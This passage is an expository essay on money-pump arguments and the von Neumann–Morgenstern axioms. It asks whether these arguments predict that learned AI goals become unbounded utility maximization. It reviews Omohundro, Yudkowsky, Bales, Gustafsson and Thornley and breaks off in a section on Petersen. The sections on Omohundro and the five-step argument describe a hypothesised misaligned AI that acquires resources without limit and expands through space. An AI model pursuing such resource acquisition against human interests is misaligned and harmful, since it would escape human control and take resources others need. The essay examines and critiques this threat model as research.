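# Do money-pump arguments push learned goals toward unbounded utility maximization?

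## The argument and the terms it uses

A money pump is a series of choices, known in advance, in which an agent's preferences lead it to a sure loss. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Since 2007 some writers on artificial intelligence have used them to predict that a capable enough AI system will get rid of any preferences that expose it to such losses. They expect the system to end up choosing as if it maximized the average of some numerical score, and then to seek as much matter and energy as it can get.

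The inference is most interesting for learned goals. A learned goal is whatever a trained system tends to bring about because of its training, not because someone wrote the goal in by hand. Since nobody chooses these goals directly, an argument that let us predict their general shape would be useful.

### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

In this argument, an agent prefers A to B if it would choose A over B. Bales (2023) uses this definition in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* because the aim is to predict what AI systems will do, which requires no claim about what goes on in a machine's mind. In the usual notation, A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means that it either prefers A or is indifferent, which economists call weak preference.

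Most choices have uncertain results, so the theory describes them as lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Leaving an umbrella at home is a lottery with, say, a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. A sure thing is a lottery that gives a single outcome probability 1. The expression pA + (1−p)B means a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

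A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a lottery with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Bales starts with expected monetary value. A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. But utility can differ from monetary value. Suppose the £4 is someone's bus fare home, so that losing it is three times as bad for them as winning £10 is good. If the win has utility 10 and the loss −30, the bet's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10, against 0 for walking away. A person who maximizes expected utility therefore turns down the bet, even though it makes money on average. Outside casinos,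 the probabilities are rarely given, so decision theorists normally use the agent's own degrees of belief.

An agent is coherent if there is some utility function for which it prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The agent does not have to contain this function or calculate expected utilities. Bales distinguishes the claim that future AI systems will calculate expected utilities from the weaker claim that they will act as if they did, and considers only the weaker claim because the difference does not matter for prediction.

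### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Which agents are coherent? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered this in the 1940s with four conditions on preferences between lotteries, the axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preference behaves like height: if Alice is at least as tall as Bob and Bob at least as tall as Carol, Alice is at least as tall as Carol.
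- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee, if the other 70% brings water either way.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. An agent holding the middling option B will gamble it for a good enough chance of A, even at some risk of C, and will keep B if the risk of C is high enough.

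The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u under L is at least its expected value under M.

The utility function is unique up to a change of scale. If a is greater than 0, au + b represents the same preferences as u, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. A utility of 50 therefore means nothing on its own. Ratios of utility differences, however, are the same on every scale. If the improvement from C to B is twice the improvement from B to A, it is twice as large under any choice of a and b.

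This theorem is about how preferences fit together and does not involve losses, rivals or traders. Money-pump arguments add the connection between breaking an axiom and losing something.

### A three-item cycle

The simplest money pump works on an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the agent starts with A and will pay a penny for any swap that gets it something it prefers. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a penny, and it accepts because it prefers C to A. It then pays a penny to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. The agent now has A again but is three pence poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle and take another three pence each time.

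No utility function fits this agent's preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). The trader has not lied or hidden anything. The agent could see all three offers coming, and it wanted to make each swap considered on its own. Yet it has followed a dominated strategy, which is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. If it had refused every offer, it would still have A and the three pence.

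### How the argument reached AI

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, brought this reasoning to AI. In 2007 his company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on software that could understand its own behaviour and improve itself. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he starts by pointing out that an AI system produced by some complicated process has no obvious reason to obey axioms that economists find sensible. He thought a stronger argument would show that a system loses something by breaking them.

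Omohundro restated the theory in terms of vulnerabilities. Anything a system does, including computing, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). A vulnerability is anything that uses up these resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. His first example was a person who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. This person drives in circles, wasting time and energy even though no trader is taking their money. An agent can also be vulnerable when it chooses between gambles, if a bookmaker can put together bets that it accepts but that lose it money whatever the outcome. Omohundro concluded that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a "rational economic agent", which has a utility function and a set of probabilities, and takes the action with the highest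 expected utility.

Omohundro argued that an AI system would get rid of the kinds of vulnerabilities that people and animals keep, because it could foresee problems. He gave the example of a male bird that took its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among such bumpers, but evolution corrects only the mistakes that circumstances bring out. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself can look for weaknesses that nothing has yet exposed, and has a reason to repair each one it finds. In his March 2008 talk in Memphis, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro added that the repair must not take too many resources. He also said that competitors put outside pressure on an agent, because they gain by finding its irrationalities and taking its money.

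Omohundro then extended the argument to resources. An efficient maximizer turns matter, energy, space and time into expected utility, and for almost any goal, more of these means more success. He therefore expected a drive to acquire them even in a system whose only goal was to win games of chess: "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." The machine would need a spaceship because most resources are in space. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) lists "rapid physical expansion" among the results of this drive. *The basic AI drives* (2008) defines drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

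Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the argument further in the following decade. His introduction to it, Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, opens with a cycle of preferences among pizza toppings that costs the eater a penny, then moves to trades in which nobody has stated a circular preference. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost three apples and gained nothing, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three. Yudkowsky argues that if no consistent set of relative values explains a series of trades, some rearrangement of the trades would have left the trader with more of one thing and no less of any other. Once every good has a consistent exchange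 rate with every other, one can introduce utility as a common unit.

Yudkowsky makes a parallel case for choices under uncertainty, in which a person whose preferences between gambles violate independence pays a penny to throw a switch and another penny to throw it back. He calls these demonstrations intuitive arguments, not proofs, and regards them as glimpses of a large family of mathematical results that all point to expected utility ("All roads lead to Rome"). He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but replies that if a machine is far more capable than we are, we may be unable to spot the mistakes it still makes, and then it will look coherent to us. He makes no claim about the content of an agent's goals. For example, three toppings can be strictly ranked in six ways, and an eater with any of these rankings will avoid paying to go in circles.

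The argument is still used to teach the subject. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a September 2026 survey that invites mathematicians into the field, states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and then asks why anyone should expect real agents to maximize expected utility. One reason is "selection against exploitable inconsistencies". An agent with intransitive preferences pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, only poorer, so competition may over time favour agents that look like maximizers even if nobody designed them to be. Levine also mentions reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, which scores their actions with a numerical reward. This puts an objective into the training process, but Levine warns that the trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own goal. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses the theorem's four axioms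 to assess the rationality of large language models.

### The argument in five steps

Bales traces the argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky and gives it three premises, which correspond to the first three steps below. The last two steps extend the argument from coherence to expansion.

1. Agents that are not coherent are open to exploitation. The three-item cycle shows this for one way of breaking transitivity. For the step to hold in full, each of the four axioms needs a money pump of its own, so that an agent that breaks any of them faces some series of trades ending in a sure loss.

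2. Training or self-revision will remove exploitable preferences. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, distinguishes three ways in which this could happen. The agent may have reason to reform itself; the designers or selection procedures that produce it may have reason to make it more coherent; or coherent agents may simply do better in competition with incoherent ones. Bales rests the step mainly on the second. Developers will put a great deal of work into making their systems competent, and a system that gives things away for nothing is to that extent incompetent.

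3. Being coherent tells us something about behaviour. If every possible course of action were equally likely from a maximizer of expected utility, it would be no use to know that a system is one. Grace's reason for thinking that coherence is informative is that incoherent agents work against themselves. Two people who keep changing places at the wheel, each with a different destination in mind, will not get far in either direction. An agent that has settled its internal conflicts puts all its effort behind the same outcomes, and so looks more like something in pursuit of a goal.

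4. The resulting utility function is unbounded or wide in scope. An unbounded utility function is one whose values have no finite limit. Scope is how much of space and time a goal is about: a goal of keeping one room warm tonight has a narrow scope, and a goal concerning every room that will ever exist has a very wide one. Omohundro did not set this out as a separate step, since he thought that almost any goal gains from extra resources. He did consider giving systems goals with built-in limits on the resources they use, and expected the pressure to acquire more to remain.

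5. Such an agent expands without limit. There is always some further quantity of matter or energy that would raise its expected utility, and so it keeps on acquiring them for as long as it is able to.

Step 5 links money pumps to the claim that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would spread through space. Nearly all matter and energy lies beyond the Earth, so an agent that always has a use for more has a reason to acquire it. The size of the possible loss also depends on this step, because a system whose goals could be fully met with one planet's resources would leave the rest of the universe for others to use.

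## What money pumps show about each axiom

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to provide the four money pumps that step 1 needs. He thinks he succeeds for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is "almost" a money pump.

His conclusions are about rationality. He counts an agent's preferences as irrational if, in some possible situation, they would make it knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free, even if that situation never arises. Bales wants to predict what AI systems will do, and warns that results about rationality might not carry over to prediction, though he thinks it plausible that these do.

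### Transitivity

Gustafsson's example of a cycle is a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. In those cases, the drinker prefers less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because of a sweet tooth. If A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps, then A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

In the usual pump, the trader makes the same three offers as in the earlier example (C for A, B for C, then A for B), but charges a small price for the last one. Let A⁻ stand for A minus that price. Gustafsson assumes that any strict preference survives a low enough price, so the trader can choose one at which A⁻ ≻ B. Without this assumption, an agent could escape the pump by never being willing to pay for anything. A drinker who treats each offer as if it were the last accepts all three and ends up with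 A⁻.

But a money pump must work on an agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance, and such an agent can plan. For example, it can use backward induction, working out its last choice first and reasoning back to the present. At the third offer, the agent would swap B for A⁻. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A⁻, and since it prefers C, it would refuse and keep C. So accepting the first offer leads to C, while refusing it leads to A. The agent accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with a cup it prefers to the one it started with, without paying anything.

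The philosopher Frederic Schick raised this objection in 1986. Gustafsson agrees that it defeats the old pump in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (2024). *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents a pump that the objection does not defeat. The agent again starts with A. The trader first offers to go away in return for a small payment. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B in exchange for A. If the agent refuses that too, the trader offers C in exchange for A. The table works backwards from the last offer.

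| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accepts, since C ≻ A |
| Second: B for A | B | C, by the third offer | Accepts, since B ≻ C |
| First: pay to end the trading | A⁻ | B, by the second offer | Pays, since A⁻ ≻ B |

The agent pays to keep A, although it would have kept A for free if it had refused all three offers. Foresight leads the agent to pay, so it doesn't protect the agent. If the agent's preferences stay cyclic after small changes in its wealth, Gustafsson can extend the series of offers until the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

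An earlier pump, which Rabinowicz published in 2000, also worked against agents with foresight, by repeating offers that they had turned down. But it assumed that an agent would trust itself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally, which is hard to defend. The upfront pump avoids this assumption because every choice that backward induction recommends in it ends the trading. Suppose the agent could reach the third offer without having made a mistake. It would then accept C, so refusing B at the second offer would have been a mistake after all. Suppose instead that it could reach the second offer without a mistake. It would accept B there, so refusing to pay at the start would have been a mistake, because paying would have given it A⁻, which it prefers to B. A rational agent with these preferences therefore pays at once.

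The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggests another escape, which he calls self-regulation. Roughly, the agent avoids any path that might end in an outcome it would never pick from the full list of outcomes on offer. It would not pick A⁻ from a list that also contained A, so it refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the reasoning just given is still a reason not to refuse. He also builds a version with gambles in which both options at the first choice lead to something the agent would not pick from the full list, so Ahmed's rule doesn't help it choose.

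Transitivity also rules out some preferences that don't form a strict cycle, such as A ≻ B ≻ C with indifference between A and C. An agent with these preferences need not trade A for C at the third offer of the upfront pump, so the pump's reasoning cannot start. Gustafsson solves this by deriving a strict cycle. If A⁻ is A minus a payment small enough that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, then an agent that is indifferent between C and A should prefer C to A⁻. This gives the cycle B ≻ C ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, and the upfront pump works on it.

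Gustafsson concedes that the step from C ∼ A to C ≻ A⁻ is itself a small piece of transitivity. He therefore gives a second derivation, using three gambles on a draw with three possible results:

| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

Compared with G₂, G₁ gives A instead of B, B instead of C, and C instead of A. The first two changes are improvements and the agent is indifferent to the third, so it should prefer G₁ to G₂. By the same reasoning it should prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁, so its preferences again form a cycle. This version needs only the principle that a gamble is better if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some case that has a chance of happening.

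Neither derivation covers an agent that has A ≻ B ≻ C and a preferential gap between A and C. An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it prefers neither and would still prefer neither if one of them were slightly improved. Gustafsson relies on completeness to exclude this case.

### Independence

Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than an even chance of $3 million, because they do not want to risk getting nothing. Some of the same people prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since they now risk getting nothing either way and $3 million is the bigger prize. But the second pair of options is only the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing added to both. No utility function fits both preferences. If $0 has utility 0, then:

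- the first preference requires u($1M) > ½u($3M);
- the second requires ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), which is the same as ½u($3M) > u($1M).

Gustafsson's pump for independence uses this conflict to make the agent lose money. Suppose the agent holds a lottery ticket. With probability 2/3, the ticket survives a first draw, and a fair coin then decides whether it pays $3 million or nothing. Otherwise it is worthless. Before the draw, a trader asks for, say, $100 to make no further offers. If the agent refuses and the ticket survives, the trader will offer $1 million for it before the coin toss.

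The agent considers the later choice first. It prefers $1 million to the coin toss, so it will sell the ticket if the ticket survives. Refusing the trader now would therefore give the agent a two-in-three chance of $1 million, while paying would keep a one-in-three chance of $3 million, less $100. The agent prefers the second option as long as the fee is small enough, so it pays. The three columns of results below are equally likely.

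| Plan | Ticket fails | Ticket survives, coin loses | Ticket survives, coin wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 and keep the ticket | −$100 | −$100 | $3,000,000 − $100 |
| Refuse to pay, then sell | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Refuse both offers | $0 | $0 | $3,000,000 |

The agent cannot count on itself to turn down the $1 million, so it follows the first plan, which leaves it $100 worse off than the third would, whatever happens.

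A related pump deals with the Allais paradox, the best-known objection to independence. The economist Maurice Allais noticed that people tend to prefer $1 million for certain (L₁) to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (L₂). They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million (L₄) to an 11% chance of $1 million (L₃). Suppose that someone with these preferences holds a gamble on a fair coin that yields L₃ on heads and L₂ on tails. After the toss they would pay, say, $2 to swap L₃ for L₄, or L₂ for L₁. But these swaps don't change the overall chances before the toss, which are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing either way. A person who foresees wasting the $2 will pay a trader $1 beforehand to prevent the later offers, though refusing every offer would have cost nothing. Gustafsson thinks that even someone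 who dislikes risk should accept the reasoning, because it never requires them to prefer a riskier prospect.

The independence axiom in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a little stronger than the lottery-ticket pump supports. That pump works against an agent whose preference between two options reverses when the same chance of a third thing is mixed into both. The axiom also rules out the preference turning into indifference. For that case, Gustafsson again adds a small price to one option to produce a reversal, and this derivation uses transitivity. He uses completeness to rule out the preference turning into a preferential gap.

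### Resolute choice

In all these pumps, the agent considers only what it can still get when it makes each choice. Even if it planned to refuse every offer, it accepts one that it prefers to what it has. A resolute agent instead carries out its plan, even where it might choose differently if it decided afresh. In the upfront pump, it plans to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps A without paying.

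To keep to its plan, an agent with cyclic preferences must turn down C at the third offer and keep A, although it prefers C to A and no later choice depends on what it does. Likewise, the holder of the lottery ticket must turn down $1 million in favour of a coin toss that it likes less. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the descriptions of the outcomes are supposed to include everything the agent cares about, so an agent that still prefers C has no reason to choose A. One might answer that an agent that can keep to the plan saves the trader's fee. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to make the plan at the start, but by the third offer the fee is no longer at stake, and the agent would get C, which it prefers, by abandoning the plan.

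An agent could be resolute in other ways. It could change its preferences when it makes the plan, so that it no longer wants C. It then escapes the trader, but only by giving up the preferences that made it a target. As Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." The agent could also bind itself so that it cannot accept later offers. That adds an option missing from the original series of choices, and a trader could make binding cost more than the fee. Or the agent could value keeping to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because by the third offer the agent's reasons for making the plan no longer apply. If the agent instead cares, for its own sake, about not being money-pumped, he replies that when the trader in the old pump finally offers A for B at a price, the agent can no longer keep A for free, and that lost opportunity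 is a sunk cost.

These objections are weaker when the aim is prediction. An engineer could build a system that sticks to its plans, whatever philosophers think of its rationality, and it would lose nothing to the pumps above. But Bales defines preference by choice, so if a system picks C over A when it starts afresh, and A over C once it has made a plan, its preference between the two depends on its past.

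The milder policy is to keep to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it, so it never requires an agent to choose against its preferences. It does not protect the agent with cyclic preferences, because that agent prefers to depart. But Gustafsson acknowledges that if rationality required this policy, it would block his money-pump argument for completeness.

### Continuity

In Gustafsson's example of a continuity violation, someone prefers two candy bars (A) to one (B), and one to sudden death (C), but would not accept any risk of death to get the second bar. In symbols, A ≻ B ≻ C, yet B ≻ pA + (1−p)C for every p below 1.

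Bales considers what a trader could do with such an agent. Let A⁻ be A minus one penny, and suppose as before that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. By transitivity, the agent prefers A⁻ to every gamble between A and C, so if it holds such a gamble, it will pay a penny to have A for certain. It will pay the same penny whether the risk of C is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, even though the benefit of removing the risk shrinks towards nothing.

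Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the agent does not suffer a sure loss. Each penny it pays removes a real risk of something it thinks terrible. He concludes that step 1, as it stands, is false or at least unsupported, since nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. Gustafsson's own argument here relies on a further principle, which forbids paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the chances. He admits it may be less plausible than the rule against paying for what one could keep for free, though he still finds it compelling. He also considers the opposite kind of agent, which will give up B for any chance of A, however slight. Such an agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of a prize. Gustafsson thinks it should presumably be willing to pay any finite sum for that chance, which he regards as fanatical.

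Bales considers three ways to repair the argument. One is to claim that advanced AI systems will avoid quasi-exploitation too, but he doubts this. A system built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so accept some fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. It is not clear that others could take advantage of such a system. If a stranger promised it infinite value in return for £100, the stranger might be lying, so the system would have to consider whether paying was the best way to pursue infinite value, and it would probably find a better use for the money.

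The argument could also do without continuity. Mathematicians have models of agents that satisfy only the other axioms, and some that also drop completeness. In the simplest of these models, the agent ranks its concerns by importance and considers a less important one only when its options tie on all the more important ones. Bales cautions that we may be able to predict less if we impose fewer axioms. The remaining repair is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that exploitation enforces it. Bales takes this option seriously, as long as those who use the model remember that they have made the assumption.

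### The "coherence theorems"

Writers on AI often support step 1 by citing coherence theorems. To support it, a theorem would have to show that any agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy. None of the results usually called coherence theorems shows this.

| Result | Where it starts | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences between lotteries with given probabilities | The agent acts as an expected-utility maximizer exactly when its preferences satisfy the four axioms |
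| Savage's theorem | Preferences between acts with uncertain results, with no probabilities given | If the preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, some utilities and probabilities together fit them |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Preferences between propositions, including propositions about what the agent does | A similar result, from different axioms |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief that determine which bets the agent accepts | A bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss if its beliefs break the laws of probability, or if it revises them by a non-standard rule |
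| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions | The degrees of belief behave like probabilities |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences over results in each possible circumstance | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances |

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey are representation theorems. They connect a set of axioms with a way of describing an agent, and they do not involve losses. An agent that violates an axiom does not fit the description, but it may not lose anything as a result. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, and Gustafsson counts them as money pumps for beliefs, but they concern how confident an agent should be, not what it should want. Someone with coherent beliefs about tomorrow's weather can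 still have cyclic preferences about coffee. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs and does not involve losses.

The complete class theorem comes closest, since it links domination directly to expected utility. Suppose someone going out can take an umbrella, a raincoat or nothing. The umbrella has utility 4 and the raincoat has utility 3, whether or not it rains, while taking nothing has utility 0 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry. The umbrella dominates the raincoat, so no probability of rain makes the raincoat the best choice. The other two policies are undominated, and each is best for some probabilities of rain. The umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above one in three, and taking nothing is best if it is below.

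The theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, and defenders of the coherence argument think money pumps can justify both assumptions. A trader can bankrupt an agent whose preferences run in a circle. If an agent has no preference between two goods, it will presumably let the trader swap them in whichever direction suits the trader.

This reply has two weaknesses. The pump against circular preferences establishes only that there are no cycles, which is less than transitivity. And the remark about swapping goods is itself a money pump for completeness, so the defender must show that this pump works before using the theorem. Every result in the umbrella example had a numerical utility, but an agent with a preferential gap between two results has no such utilities, because no single scale can represent that it prefers neither and would still prefer neither if one became slightly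 better. The proof needs utilities because it treats each policy as a point with these numbers as its coordinates, and finds the probabilities by drawing a line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, that separates the undominated policy from any point that would beat it.

Gustafsson's money pumps give reasons to accept the axioms, but they don't supply the missing theorem either. They depend on substantive assumptions, such as that an agent should base its choices only on what it can still get.

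### How much rests on completeness

Gustafsson points out that the order in which he defends the axioms matters. His money pump for completeness uses none of the other axioms. His argument for transitivity relies on completeness, his argument for independence on completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity on the other three. If the pump for completeness fails, none of the other axioms has a full defence.

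Some of the pumps work without completeness. The upfront pump works against a cycle of strict preferences of any length, whether or not the agent has preference gaps elsewhere. Gustafsson can also extend it to cycles in which some steps are indifference, as long as at least one is strict. The lottery-ticket pump needs neither completeness nor transitivity, because it works on a reversal of preference. So there is a case that advanced agents will avoid cycles and reversals even if their preferences are incomplete.

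That is not enough for expected utility. An agent can have A ≻ B ≻ C with a preferential gap between A and C, or a firm preference that turns into a gap when both options become less likely. Such an agent has no cycles or reversals, and none of the pumps in this section forces it into a loss. Yet no utility function represents its preferences. Omohundro left out completeness when he derived expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities, and so treated an agent without cycles as if it had a full ranking of its options.

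The first step of the argument therefore depends largely on whether a money pump can force an agent to close its preferential gaps. Bales suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is modelling how AI systems behave. But he notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that no such pump works when the question is whether AI systems will become expected-utility maximizers.

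## How incomplete preferences avoid money pumps

Thornley's argument depends on a distinction between two ways of having no preference. An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have a preferential gap. A gap is easy to mistake for indifference because an agent that has to choose will pick something in either case. But an arbitrary choice doesn't prove indifference. If it did, every agent would satisfy completeness automatically, and nobody would need a money pump to defend it.

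### The sweetening test

Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills will choose whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone might also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg may leave them just as undecided. If it does, they have a preferential gap.

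Gustafsson makes this insensitivity part of what he means by a gap, because otherwise the distinction between gaps and indifference would have no practical consequences. Relabelling all the indifference of an agent that satisfies expected utility theory as gaps would not make the agent any more exploitable. He also assumes that the insensitivity is symmetrical, so if an agent stays undecided when A gets slightly worse, there is also some way of making B slightly worse that leaves it undecided.

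A small model makes this more exact. Suppose an agent gives each option two scores, one for its money value and one for its sentimental value. It prefers X to Y only if X scores at least as high as Y on both and higher on at least one. The options are:

- A = (10, 2), the egg;
- A⁻ = (9, 2), the egg minus a small payment;
- B = (2, 10), the album.

The agent prefers A to A⁻, but it has no preference between B and either of them. It would still be undecided between the egg and the album if the egg were improved to A⁺ = (11, 2), so its preferences are incomplete and it isn't indifferent. Its preferences are still transitive, and if the agent judges lotteries by the average of each score, they also satisfy independence.

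Economists often represent incomplete preferences with a family of utility functions instead of a single one. The agent weakly prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the family rates it at least as high. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, proves a representation theorem of this kind for choices whose results are quantum measurements. The paper quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, both as a description of real people and as a standard for them.

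### A pump that permits a loss

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness in 1997. The agent starts with the egg (A). A trader offers to swap it for the album (B), and then to swap the album for A⁻. The agent does not prefer A to B, or B to A⁻, so it may accept each swap. If it accepts both, it ends up with (9, 2) when it could have kept (10, 2).

| What the agent does | What it ends up with | Could it have had something it prefers? |
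|---|---|---|
| Refuses B | A = (10, 2) | No |
| Accepts B, refuses A⁻ | B = (2, 10) | No |
| Accepts B, accepts A⁻ | A⁻ = (9, 2) | Yes, A |

An agent with incomplete preferences can lose in this pump but is not forced to, because it can refuse either offer without going against any of its preferences. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and thinks it would be a poor scheme for a real trader, who might end up with an egg instead of an album. By contrast, an agent with cyclic preferences pays in the upfront pump because it prefers paying to what it expects to happen otherwise.

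Gustafsson still thinks that an agent that makes both swaps has been irrational. He argues that the later swap can't be the mistake, because by then the agent can no longer keep A, and what it gave up is a sunk cost. So the mistake was to accept the album. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does afterwards, so accepting the album is a mistake even if the agent would go on to keep it. On his view, an agent with a gap should therefore refuse the album as a precaution.

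This precaution protects the agent from Chang's pump, but Gustafsson uses it to build another pump, which does force a loss. Let A⁻⁻ = (8, 2) be the egg minus a larger payment, and let B⁻ = (2, 9) be a slightly damaged album. The agent holds A and receives up to four offers for it. The table goes through these offers in reverse order, starting with the last.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | What it does |
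|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: B⁻ for A | B⁻ | A | Either, since it has no preference |
| Third: B for A | B | A or B⁻ | Accepts, since refusing could lead to something worse than B and to nothing better |
| Second: A⁻⁻ for A | A⁻⁻ | B, by the third offer | Either, since it has no preference |
| First: A⁻ for A | A⁻ | A⁻⁻ or B | Accepts, since refusing could lead to something worse than A⁻ and to nothing better |

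The agent accepts A⁻ at once, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer. This is Gustafsson's money pump for completeness, and the rest of his case for expected utility theory depends on it.

### Thornley's policy

Thornley replies that an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down.

In Chang's pump, the agent can still swap the egg for the album, and in doing so it turns down A. When the trader then offers A⁻, which is worse than A, the policy rules it out and the agent keeps the album. The agent has no preference between the album and A⁻, so keeping the album is no worse by its own standards.

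The policy also defeats Gustafsson's four-offer pump. An agent that has refused B will not accept B⁻ at the fourth offer, so refusing B now leads to A. An agent that has refused A⁻ will not accept A⁻⁻ at the second offer. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B. One of these is better than A⁻ and neither is worse, so the same caution that led the agent to pay in the table now leads it to refuse the first offer.

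Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent choose something against its preferences, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will face, and it can use backward induction. Suppose an agent can have X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z.

1. If the agent goes on, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. Otherwise, backward induction would have told it to take X.
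2. Suppose the policy then makes it act against a preference. It must rule out one option, say Y, and leave only Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z.
3. The policy rules out Y only if the agent prefers X to Y.
4. Since the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, by transitivity it prefers X to Z.
5. So Y and Z are both worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

Thornley says the proof extends easily to larger series of choices. By transitivity, any option worse than a forbidden one is also forbidden, so the policy never leaves the agent with an option worse than one it ruled out.

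The agent needs to know what offers are coming. Suppose it swaps the egg for the album, expecting no more offers. The trader then takes back the album and lets the agent choose between A⁻ and A⁻⁻. The policy forbids both, because both are worse than the egg the agent turned down. But Thornley thinks such a loss need not mean that the agent's preferences are defective, since we can blame its ignorance instead. An agent with complete preferences can also lose out by not foreseeing a trader's next move.

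Gustafsson would object that the agent's earlier refusal of A is a sunk cost by the time the trader offers A⁻ for the album. This objection is stronger against a resolute agent with cyclic preferences, which has to turn down something it prefers. Thornley's agent has no preference between A⁻ and the album, so it can let its past refusals decide without going against its preferences, just as it could toss a coin. As with resolute choice, the objection also matters less if we only want to predict what a system will do. A drawback of the policy is that the agent must remember what it has turned down.

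### Petersen's theorems

Thornley states the policy in terms of options the agent has turned down, which is slightly too narrow. Suppose an agent has to pick one of two doors. The first leads to a choice between B and A⁻, and the second leads to a choice between A and B⁻. An agent that goes through the first door has never turned down A itself, so on a literal reading the policy allows it to take A⁻.

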